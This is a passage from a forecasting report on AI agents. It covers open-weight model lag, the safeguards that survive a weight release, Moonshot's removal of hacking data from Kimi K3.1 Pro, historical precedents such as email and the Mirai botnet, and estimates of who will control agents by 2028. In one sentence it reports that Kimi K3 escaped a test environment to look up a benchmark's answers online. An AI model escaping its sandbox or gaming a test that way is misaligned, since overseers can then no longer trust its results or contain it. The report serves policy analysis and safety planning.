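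The same method gives a rough forecast. If a closed model gained a new general ability on December 3, 2026, a lag of 64 to 175 days would mean that an open-weight model gained it between February 5 and May 27, 2027. With Barry's lag of six to seven months for hacking, a new hacking ability would reach an open-weight model in June or early July. Planners would have until then to prepare, for example by fixing the software that a new hacking ability threatens.

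These dates are for availability, not widespread use. They also depend on someone releasing the weights, which governments may discourage. In October, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the final rules treated published weights as an export, some Chinese models could be released later or without certain abilities.

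### What it takes to run a leading model

Few people can run K3.1 Pro, even though it is free, because its weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce the memory to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

A high-end home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights would fill 44 such cards. A server with eight processors, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, could hold the weights and have about 136 gigabytes left for the text its agents are working on.

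Large models often use only a small part of their weights for each token. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may use different weights. The design favors hosts, which can keep one copy in memory and run it for many customers at once.

The 2026 shortage of memory chips increases that advantage. Suppose a host's 1.4-terabyte copy serves 200 agents at a time, or 7 gigabytes of weights per agent. If memory prices rise by $10 per gigabyte, the host's cost rises by $70 per agent, while a hobbyist who wants a private copy for one agent pays $14,000 more. These numbers are invented, but a private owner always bears the whole increase. A host may also raise its prices, but its customers can switch to another host without buying hardware.

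People who already own suitable machines can keep using them, so the shortage slows new home installations more than it reduces existing ones. It also makes smaller models more attractive. An agent that sorts email may run well on one graphics card, so the cost of the leading models limits what home agents can do more than it limits their number.

### Which safeguards survive release

Releasing the weights costs a developer most of its control, but some protections remain.

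| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Copy at a host | Copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer can do both | Host can do both | Nobody can |
| Improved safeguards | Reach every customer | Depend on the host installing them | Depend on the owner installing them |
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain unless someone removes them | Remain unless the owner removes them |
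| Dangerous material left out of training | Stays out | Stays out unless someone retrains the model on it | Stays out unless the owner retrains the model on it |
| License terms | Developer can close the account | Developer can sue | Developer may never learn of a violation |

Trained refusals cover most ordinary personal agents, and fail mainly with the owners who want to do harm.

Licenses are most effective at restricting companies. The licenses for DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 allow almost any use, but others set conditions. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's license requires hosting services with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and GLM-5.3's requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Courts haven't tested most of these terms.

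The companies that revenue thresholds affect include the large hosts, which can still see and stop agents. As a useful side effect, a developer could in principle use its agreement with a host to require monitoring for misuse, though this would not affect a hobbyist with a private copy.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing training data

Leaving material out of training is the most durable safeguard in the table, because a model can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had found that the model's hacking ability grew as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

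Moonshot then tested the model on real software flaws in a controlled environment, with three attempts at each task. It ran the same test on a version it had trained without the removal.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The comparison is valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. It shows that removing data can reduce a dangerous ability and that the reduction can last after release. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks.

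But the effect was modest. The version without the removal scored 57.2 points above K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points above it, keeping 83% of the gain. Good programmers learn much of what hackers need to know, and the same may be true of models. If so, a developer couldn't remove much more of the hacking ability without also making the model worse at programming.

The test also can't show whether someone could restore the missing ability by training the downloaded model on security material. Maier adds that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison with closed models because it relies on an internal benchmark. Removing security material also doesn't address other ways that agents misbehave. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

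Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help defenders, especially organizations with old software that nobody reviews. There is some support for this in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital takes longer.

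An attacker choosing an open-weight model would also compare the alternatives. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own measurements, so Moonshot's restraint did little to lower the capability of the best model available for download.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that are more capable at hacking than the best existing models. It considers K3.1 Pro acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were better at hacking. The level this rule permits rises as closed models improve. The rule can therefore delay when a hacking ability becomes available without oversight, but it sets no upper limit on that ability.

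## What the history of earlier software suggests

Email is one of four precedents for the split between organizations and independent owners. Very few people run their own mail server, although anyone has been able to since 1982. Similarly, anyone who downloads a model can in principle run an agent without a company's help. The other precedents are open-source software, the phones and cloud services that employees brought to work, and botnets, which are networks of machines controlled without their owners' consent.

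### Email moved to a few hosts

Every email domain (the part of an address after the @) has a public record that lists the server accepting its mail. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, used these records to follow 93,538 popular domains for four years. Because the record alone can mislead, they also checked the servers' certificates and greetings. For example, gsipartners.com appears from its record to have its own mail server, but the server's certificate and greeting show that it is Google's. With these checks, they misidentified or couldn't identify the mail provider for only 21 of 1,200 domains that they had labeled by hand.

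| Who handled the domain's mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's owner | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| The five largest companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |

Self-hosting fell by about a third. At that rate it halves every seven years, which is slow compared with any change seen so far in agents. Self-hosting was already rare among small sites. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 1,836 (0.3%) ran their own mail server in 2021, while the web-hosting company GoDaddy handled mail for 29%.

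*They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found that Google accounted for about 29% of 508,116 domains in August and September 2026, and Microsoft for 20 to 22%. Microsoft's share looks much higher than in 2021, but the 2021 figure comes from a study of different domains, so the difference isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

Spam explains much of the move. The original email protocol had no way to verify a sender, and engineers have been adding defenses ever since. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of standards documents related to email and its security grew from under 100 to nearly 500 in two decades. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that this complexity gives people a reason to hand their server over to a specialist. Small operators also depend on their reputation with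 receiving servers, each of which applies its own rules about unwanted mail, and they have little recourse if a large host rejects their messages.

Large hosts can also set terms for people who aren't their customers. Google announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) that from February 2024 anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscription and stay below a limit on spam complaints. An earlier, milder rule had already cut unauthenticated mail to Gmail users by 75%. Customers who move to a host give up some control as well. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities, points out that a university that outsources its email may also outsource the decision about which messages reach its staff and students.

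### Do agents face the same pressures?

Agents already need a lot of upkeep. At the pace of releases described earlier, an OpenClaw owner who wanted every update had to install one about every two days. An agent that reads strangers' text also needs protection from malicious instructions, much as email needs spam filtering, and a host can spread the cost of that protection over many customers.

Reputation is a weaker pressure on agents so far. A mail server is useless if other servers refuse its messages. An agent that sorts its owner's files doesn't need any outside system to accept it, though one that shops or books travel does. If websites start admitting only agents they recognize, owners will have the same reason that small mail operators had to move to a large host.

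Servers that offer tools to agents over the internet show early signs of concentration. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 of these servers from two public directories. Of the 76 reached, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. But 56 of the 76 came from one directory, Smithery, whose reachable servers all run on its own platform. If all 56 use Cloudflare, only nine of the other 20 do. The paper dates its measurements to June 2025.

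Sohail's comparison of logins is more useful. On Smithery's platform, 53 of 56 servers required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 elsewhere. A platform's default settings may therefore secure servers that their operators would have left unsecured, although Sohail notes that careful operators may simply prefer such platforms.

The comparison with email is weak because it confuses running the servers with controlling the accounts. A firm that moves its mail to Google still opens and closes its employees' accounts, and a person with a Gmail address is still a private person. The move to large hosts changed who ran the servers much more than who was responsible for the accounts. If agents follow the same pattern, more personal agents will run at large hosts, where somebody can see and stop them, but there will not necessarily be fewer personal agents.

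Large hosts don't always use their position well. Park and colleagues tested which mail servers accept post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. Google alone accounted for about 87% of the domains that could receive mail this way. Microsoft handled a comparable number of domains, about 100,000, but its servers didn't support the encryption for any of them, including the domain of NIST, the American agency that standardized the underlying method. Smaller providers sometimes do better. APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023) reports that 68% of large email providers failed to check whether the internet address records they received were authentic, compared with 32% of smaller ones.

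### Open code on servers and at home

Linux, an open-source operating system, dates from 1991. It has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since late 2017 and runs most web servers, but only a few percent of desktop computers.

Most mail servers run open-source software too. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 94% of servers ran Exim or Postfix, both open-source programs. Yet in the same paper, Google and Microsoft, whose mail software is proprietary or unknown, handle mail for about half of the domains. Both figures can be right because a host can serve 100,000 domains from relatively few servers. Many of the servers running Exim or Postfix presumably also belong to hosting companies, since so few domain owners run their own mail servers.

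Open code can end up mostly under organizations' control. A company with thousands of servers saves a license fee on each one by using free software, and has staff who can adapt and repair it. Someone buying a laptop gets Windows or macOS with it and wants programs that run on that system, so free code offers them less. When Linux reached ordinary people, it was usually because a company had packaged it. Android phones run on Linux, for example, but Google and the phone makers decide which updates users receive.

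Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds* that at most 8.4% of the US population hosts its own software. They surveyed 1,505 people in the United States in 2022 about five uses, including file storage, websites and smart homes, and counted anyone who had set up a service themselves on a server they owned or rented. That would be around 20 million adults, far more than ever ran OpenClaw, so the figure is a very loose upper limit on how many people might run personal agents.

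The researchers then compared these people with others of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and found that self-hosters cared no more about privacy but had more technical skill and enjoyed technology more. Concern about privacy hadn't kept people away from large email hosts either. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) examined people who had published keys for PGP, a program for encrypting email, and found that Google, Microsoft and United Internet handled mail for at least 46% of the accounts that still worked. Privacy concerns are therefore unlikely to make many people run an agent at home.

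Skill may matter less for agents than it did for servers, and this is the main weakness of the comparison. A capable agent can install updates and repair its settings itself, so its owner doesn't have to know how. Changing models is also easier than changing operating systems. A hobbyist can often switch to an open-weight model by editing one setting, while a Windows user who moves to Linux may lose familiar programs. But hardware is a bigger obstacle for agents, since the leading open-weight models don't run well on an old laptop and Linux does.

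### Phones and cloud services that employees brought to work

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 as a consumer product, and employees began using it for work with or without their IT departments' approval. An update in 2008 let companies erase a lost phone that was connected to their email. In June 2010, three years after the release, Apple let companies manage large numbers of iPhones remotely. The file-sharing service Dropbox opened to the public in September 2008 and began selling a version for teams about three years later, in October 2011.

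In both cases, companies could take proper control after about three years. The makers wanted this too, because businesses pay for administrator controls. Employers had reason to accept the technology rather than ban it, because employees found it useful and would often have used it despite a ban.

These dates show only when companies could take control. Finding the unapproved services took longer. In 2015 the networking company Cisco reported that IT departments believed their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while the true number was 730. Cisco sold help with finding such services, and many of the 730 may have had only a few users each. But even if the gap was much smaller, IT departments still didn't know about most of the services in use seven years after Dropbox opened.

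Agents seem to be following the same course, but faster. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and its version for companies came out less than a year later. Unsanctioned agents are still common, though, and the history of cloud services suggests that a managed product can exist for years before most employees use it.

An unapproved agent is also harder for an employer to bring under its control than an unapproved phone. Many employers manage only the work apps on an employee's phone. An agent is harder to divide this way because its memory may contain both a customer's complaint and the employee's medical appointments. A forgotten agent can do more damage than an old Dropbox folder, because the agent can keep changing records while the folder only exposes the files in it.

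### Botnets

In the first three cases, the owner of a machine or account chose the software, but the owners of the cameras, routers and video recorders in the Mirai botnet did not choose Mirai, and most of them probably never noticed it. Mirai's operators used these devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then leveled off at 200,000 to 300,000. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, it peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 three months later.

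At its peak, Mirai controlled about one in 10,000 connected devices, based on the research firm Gartner's forecast that 6.4 billion would be in use in 2016. It carried out more than 15,000 attacks in five months. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of over one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October, Mirai disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, making many popular sites unreachable. That attack needed only a fraction of the botnet, since Dyn recorded about 107,500 addresses associated with it.

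No single event ended Mirai. A journalist identified its author in January 2017, and in February police arrested a suspect in the attack on Deutsche Telekom's customers. But the code had been public since September 30, 2016, and competing operators were already running dozens of variants, so removing one operator didn't stop the others. Police have had more success against botnets that rely on central servers, though not always for long. Emotet, which dated from 2014, lost its servers in an international operation in January 2021 but was active again that November. In terms of the persistence condition for self-funding agents, Emotet's takedown rate was very high for a few days and then dropped back.

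Over seven months, researchers saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices infected at the peak, because home devices change address often. They got a usable figure only by counting the devices active at the start of each hour. Adding up all the addresses or accounts that agents have used over a year could overstate the number of agents in the same way.

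Botnets are a closer precedent for agents that criminals run than for agents with nobody in charge. In the Mirai botnet, a person chose the targets and sent commands to the devices, and investigators could look for that person. A hacked camera costs the operator almost nothing because its owner pays for the electricity, but it can't run a large language model. An agent that spread this way would still need a model on some powerful machine, and few households own one. Mirai's size is therefore a poor guide to how many uncontrolled agents there could be. It is a better guide to harm per machine, though agents could easily do more harm because each can adapt to its target, while Mirai's devices could only repeat a few simple actions.

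### What the cases predict together

In three of the four cases, organizations came to run or manage most of the software, even though individuals could have run it themselves. This happened mostly because of upkeep and convenience, and it didn't take a law. If agents follow the same course, most will belong to companies or run as personal accounts at large hosts, and open-weight models will run more often in data centers than in homes.

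These earlier shifts happened at very different speeds. If personal agents moved to hosted services as slowly as popular domains gave up their own mail servers, the self-run share would fall by only about a quarter in three years. If companies brought unsanctioned agents under their control as they did with phones, they would have the tools within three years but might take many more to find all the agents. So even if a forecast gets the direction right, much of the change will probably still be incomplete in the next few years.

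Botnets also raise the possibility that agents outside organizations' control do much of the harm, even if they are far too few to affect the organizational share. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers largely determined which devices the Mirai botnet infected. Those manufacturers could have protected many owners who would never have secured a camera themselves. Model developers may be able to reduce harm in a similar way, because training affects even agents whose owners take no precautions.

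None of the four precedents shows how often owners forget software that keeps acting by itself. The infected cameras come closest, since many had no practical way to receive security updates. But they were harmless until someone took them over, while a forgotten agent could do damage without any attacker.

### Are these the right precedents?

Choosing other cases could lead to the opposite prediction, that independent agents will multiply. In the 1970s, nearly all computers belonged to organizations, but the personal computer later put hundreds of millions of them into private homes. File sharing survived the closure of Napster, which had depended on a central server, because people moved to programs such as BitTorrent that didn't need one.

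Even if the four cases were a random sample, they would support only a vague forecast. Suppose each case either ends mostly under organizational control or doesn't, and that every possible frequency *p* of organizational control seemed equally likely before we looked at the cases. Three of the four ended mostly under organizational control, so the best estimate of *p* is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, with a 90% interval from 34% to 92%. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't independent. Mail servers mostly run open-source software, and the employees who used Dropbox without permission were also moving files to a large host.

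To build a fairer reference class, researchers would need to fix the selection rule before looking at the outcomes. The rule could include every general-purpose technology that individuals could run on their own equipment from early on and that at least a million people used within ten years. Researchers would then record what share of each technology organizations controlled after five and ten years, using the same unit throughout. This class would include email, open-source operating systems, personal computers, file sharing, websites, chat programs and cryptocurrency wallets. It would arguably exclude phones and Dropbox, since one company ran the service from the start, and also botnets, which belong in a separate class for questions about harm.

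Partial figures exist for a few of the other candidates. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) examined about 9,300 of the most popular websites and found that five companies exclusively hosted the front pages of over 62%. DNS, the directory that translates website names into addresses, is less concentrated. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) found that the ten largest of some 3,000 providers held the records of about 30% of a million domains. Both figures have the same limitation as the email data because they describe hosting, and a private person's website still belongs to that person after it moves to Cloudflare.

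Outcomes for a single technology also differ between countries. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) finds that web hosting concentration varies widely by country, and that large regional companies often matter more than most global ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, Google and Microsoft handled mail for 65% of popular Brazilian domains, compared with 39% of popular domains overall, while Chinese domains made little use of either. A single worldwide percentage for agents could hide differences just as large, especially since many leading open-weight models come from China.

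Published evidence probably overrepresents cases of concentration, too. Nottingham argues that attempts to decentralize a technology often move the concentration elsewhere, for example from a currency's issuer to the few parties with most of the voting or mining power. But he chose his examples to explain centralization. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) uses email and the web to predict the future of the Fediverse, a group of linked social networks that anyone can join with their own server. Researchers may favor email and the web because they can measure both from public records. Software that runs on home computers leaves fewer traces, so its successes are easier to miss.

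Given the objection, these cases can't be used to estimate a percentage, but each of the causes behind them can still be compared with the situation of agents. Upkeep is a factor for agents now, though it may matter less as they learn to maintain themselves. Reputation will become a factor if websites begin to refuse unknown agents. Personal computers spread once households could afford the hardware, but the memory shortage is currently raising the cost of hardware for large models.

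## Forecasts of the split and the signs that would change them

The best-known forecasts of agent numbers come from two market research firms, Gartner and IDC. Neither firm forecasts who will control the agents, but their totals are a starting point for estimating the split.

### What the published forecasts count

Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 the average Global Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. These 500 companies would then have more than 75 million agents in total. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) predicts more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. IDC includes agents that software companies build into their products and those that firms configure or write for themselves.

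IDC and Gartner can't be counting the same thing. IDC's forecast implies about 25 million agents in 2025. Gartner's implies fewer than 7,500 at 500 of the world's largest companies, at most about 0.03% of IDC's total.

IDC's numbers also look odd on their own. Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, an IDC presentation, expects the billion agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day and use 3.7 trillion tokens. That is 17 tokens per action, hardly enough for one short sentence. Fireworks, a single host, already processes more than ten times that many tokens a day. IDC built its model in December 2025, and actual use in 2026 has probably passed at least the token forecast, so IDC's other totals need wide margins of error too.

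Both firms benefit when their readers expect very large numbers of agents. Gartner sells advice to the IT managers who would have to manage 150,000 of them, and its announcement includes six steps for doing so. In its article, IDC tells technology vendors that those who help companies govern their agents will become essential partners. Both firms mostly count what businesses buy or build, so they largely omit personal agents.

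Some forecasts use money instead. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market* (2025) forecasts the 2030 market share of agents that supervise other agents. Money is a poor measure of the split because a hobbyist pays nothing for OpenClaw itself. Deloitte offers four scenarios that it says are not forecasts. In two of them, a few companies take most of the gains from agents, but that doesn't mean they control the agents, since a company can profit from an agent it cannot stop.

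In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh reports that Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab thinks "nine out of 10 paths" lead to corporate control of agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents". Companies like Meta and Google, or firms trying to replace them, would control these agents and design them to serve their own interests.

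These researchers also have a stake, though a different one from Gartner's. Raskar leads Project NANDA, which works to keep agents open and decentralized, and a gloomy forecast makes that work look more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to build an alternative to platform agents, and Kapoor is affiliated with Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI. Raskar's figure of nine in ten expresses his pessimism and is not the result of a calculation. He gives no date, and he says he doesn't know whether a world full of agents is two years away or ten.

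### Whose agent is Muse?

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser, on September 8, 2026. It can fill in forms, book travel and pay at a checkout. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

Kapoor and colleagues would presumably call Muse a platform agent, because Meta built it and controls how it works. It is also accurate to call someone's Muse a personal agent, the class used here for any hosted agent that a private person uses.

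Raskar could therefore be right about corporate control even if the agents that organizations run for their own work become a minority. The estimate below counts personal agents on consumer platforms separately from those that people run themselves. A forecast that combined the two would be nearly useless for planning, because a regulator can reach 10 million Muse agents through one company but has no such access to agents on 10 million home computers.

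### The case for organizations and the case for dispersal

The case for organizational dominance has four premises:

1. Companies pay for much of the work that agents can do, and one large company can run thousands of them.
2. Platform companies can offer an agent to people who already use their products.
3. Upkeep, security and access to websites favor agents from large, recognized companies.
4. Most private people who want an agent will therefore take one from a platform.

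If these hold, companies will either run or host nearly all agents. The case for dispersal starts elsewhere:

1. Running a capable agent keeps getting cheaper, and open-weight models follow closed ones within months.
2. Billions of people could use an agent, and many would want several. Raskar imagines five or ten each.
3. Many of these people will choose agents that answer only to them, on their own hardware or in a private cloud.

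If these assumptions hold, agents that no company can stop will eventually outnumber the rest. Someone could accept the falling costs and the billions of users and still expect organization-controlled agents to dominate. The two forecasts differ on whether individuals will run their own agents or use a platform's.

Raskar compares the present to the age of mainframes, the large central computers that only organizations could afford, and expects a personal-computer era to follow. But he also describes a less open future that looks like today's cellphones. Phones are personal and cheap enough for billions of people, but two companies control much of what owners can do with them through the operating systems. Cheap computing makes it possible for people to run their own agents, but it doesn't make them want to.

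Kapoor and colleagues argue that platforms should win by default because the companies behind them already dominate online business, have users and workflow data, need a return on billions in AI investment, and can buy or undercut challengers. OpenClaw, which began outside these companies, is a partial counterexample. But OpenAI soon hired its creator, and more than 10 million people signed up for Muse in six weeks, while OpenClaw probably had several hundred thousand agents at its peak.

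Web traffic data support the same conclusion, though less firmly than the headlines suggest. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that the security company HUMAN recorded in October, and Muse alone sent 59%. In July, HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) had put Perplexity's Comet browser first with 47.1%, but Comet's share fell to 3.6% by October, so a lead of this kind can evidently disappear within months. However, total traffic grew roughly eightfold between August and October, while Comet's own traffic fell by only about 30%, so Muse mostly added new traffic.

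HUMAN can also count only the agents it recognizes, so its counts favor products with millions of identical copies over a hobbyist's own script. The evidence on the disputed premise still favors the platforms. Only a new development would change this, such as governments providing the public access to computing and independent models that Kapoor and colleagues want, or a scandal making people distrust a platform's agent.

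### An estimate for the end of 2028

The following estimate is this report's own. It covers agents active in December 2028.

| Input | Central value | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents doing work for organizations | 300 million | 120 to 750 million |
| Agents doing private people's tasks | 300 million | 75 million to 1.2 billion |
| Unsanctioned share of workplace agents | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Unattended share of both groups | 3% | 1% to 6% |
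| Share of supervised personal agents on a consumer platform | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Daily actions per organization-controlled agent | 200 | 70 to 600 |
| Daily actions per personal agent on a platform | 20 | 5 to 100 |
| Daily actions per agent in the other classes | 100 | 30 to 300 |

Assuming constant growth, IDC's forecast implies about 400 million agents in 2028. This report's central estimate for workplace agents is lower because IDC writes for vendors and because some agents inside applications serve consumers.

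The number of personal agents is harder to estimate. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear put the number of regular generative AI users at 2.5 billion. If 12% of them had an active agent, there would be 300 million such users. Reaching that number wouldn't require unusual growth, since Muse reached 10 million people in two countries in six weeks. But many of Muse's users may lose interest, as most Moltbook owners did.

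The 95% comes from comparing Muse with OpenClaw at its peak. The 3% for unattended agents is little more than a guess. It takes into account both pilot projects that firms abandoned without cleaning up and the many owners who switch their agents off.

IDC's totals imply that each agent takes 217 actions a day. A Muse agent that takes 80 actions on the one day in four its owner uses it averages 20 a day. A self-run agent on OpenClaw's default timer runs 48 checks a day, so at about two actions per check it takes about 100 actions a day.

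| Class | Active agents | Share | Actions per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-controlled | 231 million | 39% | 46.2 billion | 76% |
| Unsanctioned workplace | 60 million | 10% | 6.0 billion | 10% |
| Personal, on a consumer platform | 276 million | 46% | 5.5 billion | 9% |
| Personal, self-run | 15 million | 2% | 1.5 billion | 2% |
| Unattended | 18 million | 3% | 1.8 billion | 3% |

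Self-funding agents are too few to affect the table. In the central case, organizations control 39% of the agents, and those agents take 76% of the actions. If personal agents on consumer platforms are included, companies run or host about 85% of all agents, which is close to what Raskar fears.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Organizations' share of agents | Organizations' share of actions |
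|---|---|---|
| Personal agents, from 75 million to 1.2 billion | 62% to 15% | 84% to 55% |
| Workplace agents, from 120 to 750 million | 22% to 55% | 63% to 82% |
| Daily actions per platform agent, from 5 to 100 | 39% throughout | 81% to 56% |
| Unsanctioned share, from 10% to 30% | 44% to 34% | 82% to 69% |
| Unattended share, from 1% to 6% | 40% to 37% | 78% to 73% |

The number of personal agents affects the result most in both units. That number is uncertain partly because it depends on what counts as an agent. Over a billion people already use chatbots, so counting every chatbot that can carry out a few steps could put the number of personal agents above the top of the range.

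Fast adoption would probably increase the numbers of both workplace and personal agents, so the effects on the split would partly cancel out. Allowing for this, there seems to be about an 80% chance that organizations will control 20% to 60% of active agents and that those agents will take 45% to 85% of the actions.

Four questions would make it possible to score this later:

| Question | Probability of yes |
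|---|---|
| Will organizations control fewer than half of the agents active in December 2028? | 75% |
| Will organization-controlled agents take more than half of all agents' actions that month? | 85% |
| Will any single company report, by the end of February 2029, that at least 100 million people a month use its personal agent? | 70% |
| Will two companies send more than 70% of the agent requests in HUMAN's benchmark for December 2028? | 65% |

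The first study published before 2030 that explains how it sampled agents and sorts them by operator should settle the first two questions. If nobody publishes one, those questions are void. The third is the most useful in the meantime, because it tests the most important input and a company that reaches 100 million users will want to announce it.

### Eight signs to watch

Some of these measurements already exist. For others, the latest figure is only a rough proxy, and someone would have to start collecting data on the measure itself.

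| Measurement | Latest reading | Threshold | What crossing it would suggest | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions on websites with a verified identity | 2.3%, third quarter of 2026 | 20% for two quarters | Large services can start refusing unidentified agents | About a year |
| People using one platform's personal agent each month | Over 10 million set up, about 2.5 million a day | 100 million | Private people's agents are overtaking companies' | One to two years |
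| Live agent services with at least ten unconnected paying buyers a month | No count; the median paid agent on Base received $0.70 in about 100 days | 10,000 | A market exists that could support self-funding agents | 6 to 12 months |
| Open-weight share of the tokens agents use | No count for agents; 69% of all tokens on OpenRouter, 20% of usage in a broader study | 50% in broad data | Model developers are losing their view of agents | About a year |
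| Unapproved share of the agents that employers find in a full scan | No count; 10% to 30% by judgment | 30% | Employers' controls miss a large part of their own workplaces | Almost none |
| Agents' earnings divided by costs on freelance projects | About 0.3 at the median price | 1, including the cost of finding clients | Agents can pay for themselves in ordinary work | One to two years |
| Serious incidents whose operator is still unknown after 90 days | No count | 10% | Harm is moving to agents that nobody can trace | None |
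| Active home installations without an update for 90 days | No count; 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet | 25% | Owners are leaving agents unattended | Several months |

The thresholds are judgments too. They are high enough that a single odd survey or a popular new product shouldn't trigger most of them.

### Why so few agents identify themselves

The 2.3% comes from *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026), which reports that the security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September. An agent without a verified identity can still be under an organization's control. One such agent was Muse, which appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, although one of the world's largest companies runs it.

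Agents have a practical reason to hide their identity. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites under different names. They sent one request as a Chrome browser and, at nearly the same moment, an otherwise identical request as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when ChatGPT fetches a page for someone. They also repeated the browser request to measure how much each page changes on its own.

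When the researchers identified themselves as a ChatGPT agent, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused. Only 0.5% refused when the researchers called themselves Firefox, and 5.7% refused a bot with an unfamiliar name. Sites were therefore reacting to the AI name. An agent's developer can avoid most refusals by leaving the name out. If many did, the measured share of self-identified agents would fall without any change in who controls them.

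Agents that can prove who runs them get access to more pages. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real page fetcher, which works from IP addresses that the company publishes, to request pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. A hobbyist running an agent on a home connection has no equivalent way to prove identity. If websites begin to reward verified identity, a few platforms could quickly raise the identified share, while self-run agents continue to pose as browsers.

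Counting agents by unverified names can also overstate their number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that one online marketplace received 414,210 visits in a week under the name of a popular consumer agent, all of them attempts to log in with stolen passwords. These outnumbered the genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted in five industries that week by about three to two, so about 60% of a count based on names would have been fake.

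The same article describes how a telecom company noticed an agent disguised as a desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to install it, but nearly all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet. Hobbyists running their own agents would update at different times. This kind of detection finds platform agents much more easily than self-run ones, which is another reason to expect traffic data to exaggerate concentration.

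Companies that sell detection also disagree with each other. Rijo calculates from HUMAN's data that Muse sent about 40% of agent requests in September. HUMAN's early figure was 72%, a daily average over an unstated period. Its competitor DataDome found 33%, after detecting Muse for only the last nine days of the month. A forecaster should follow one company's series and not mix figures from different companies.

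The share of all web traffic that comes from bots is the wrong number to watch, because most bots aren't agents. Across the more than 5,000 sites in Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, only 28% of bot traffic is related to AI, and part of that comes from programs that collect training data. Estimates of the bot share also differ. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives 35.5% of all web requests, so the two probably count different kinds of request.

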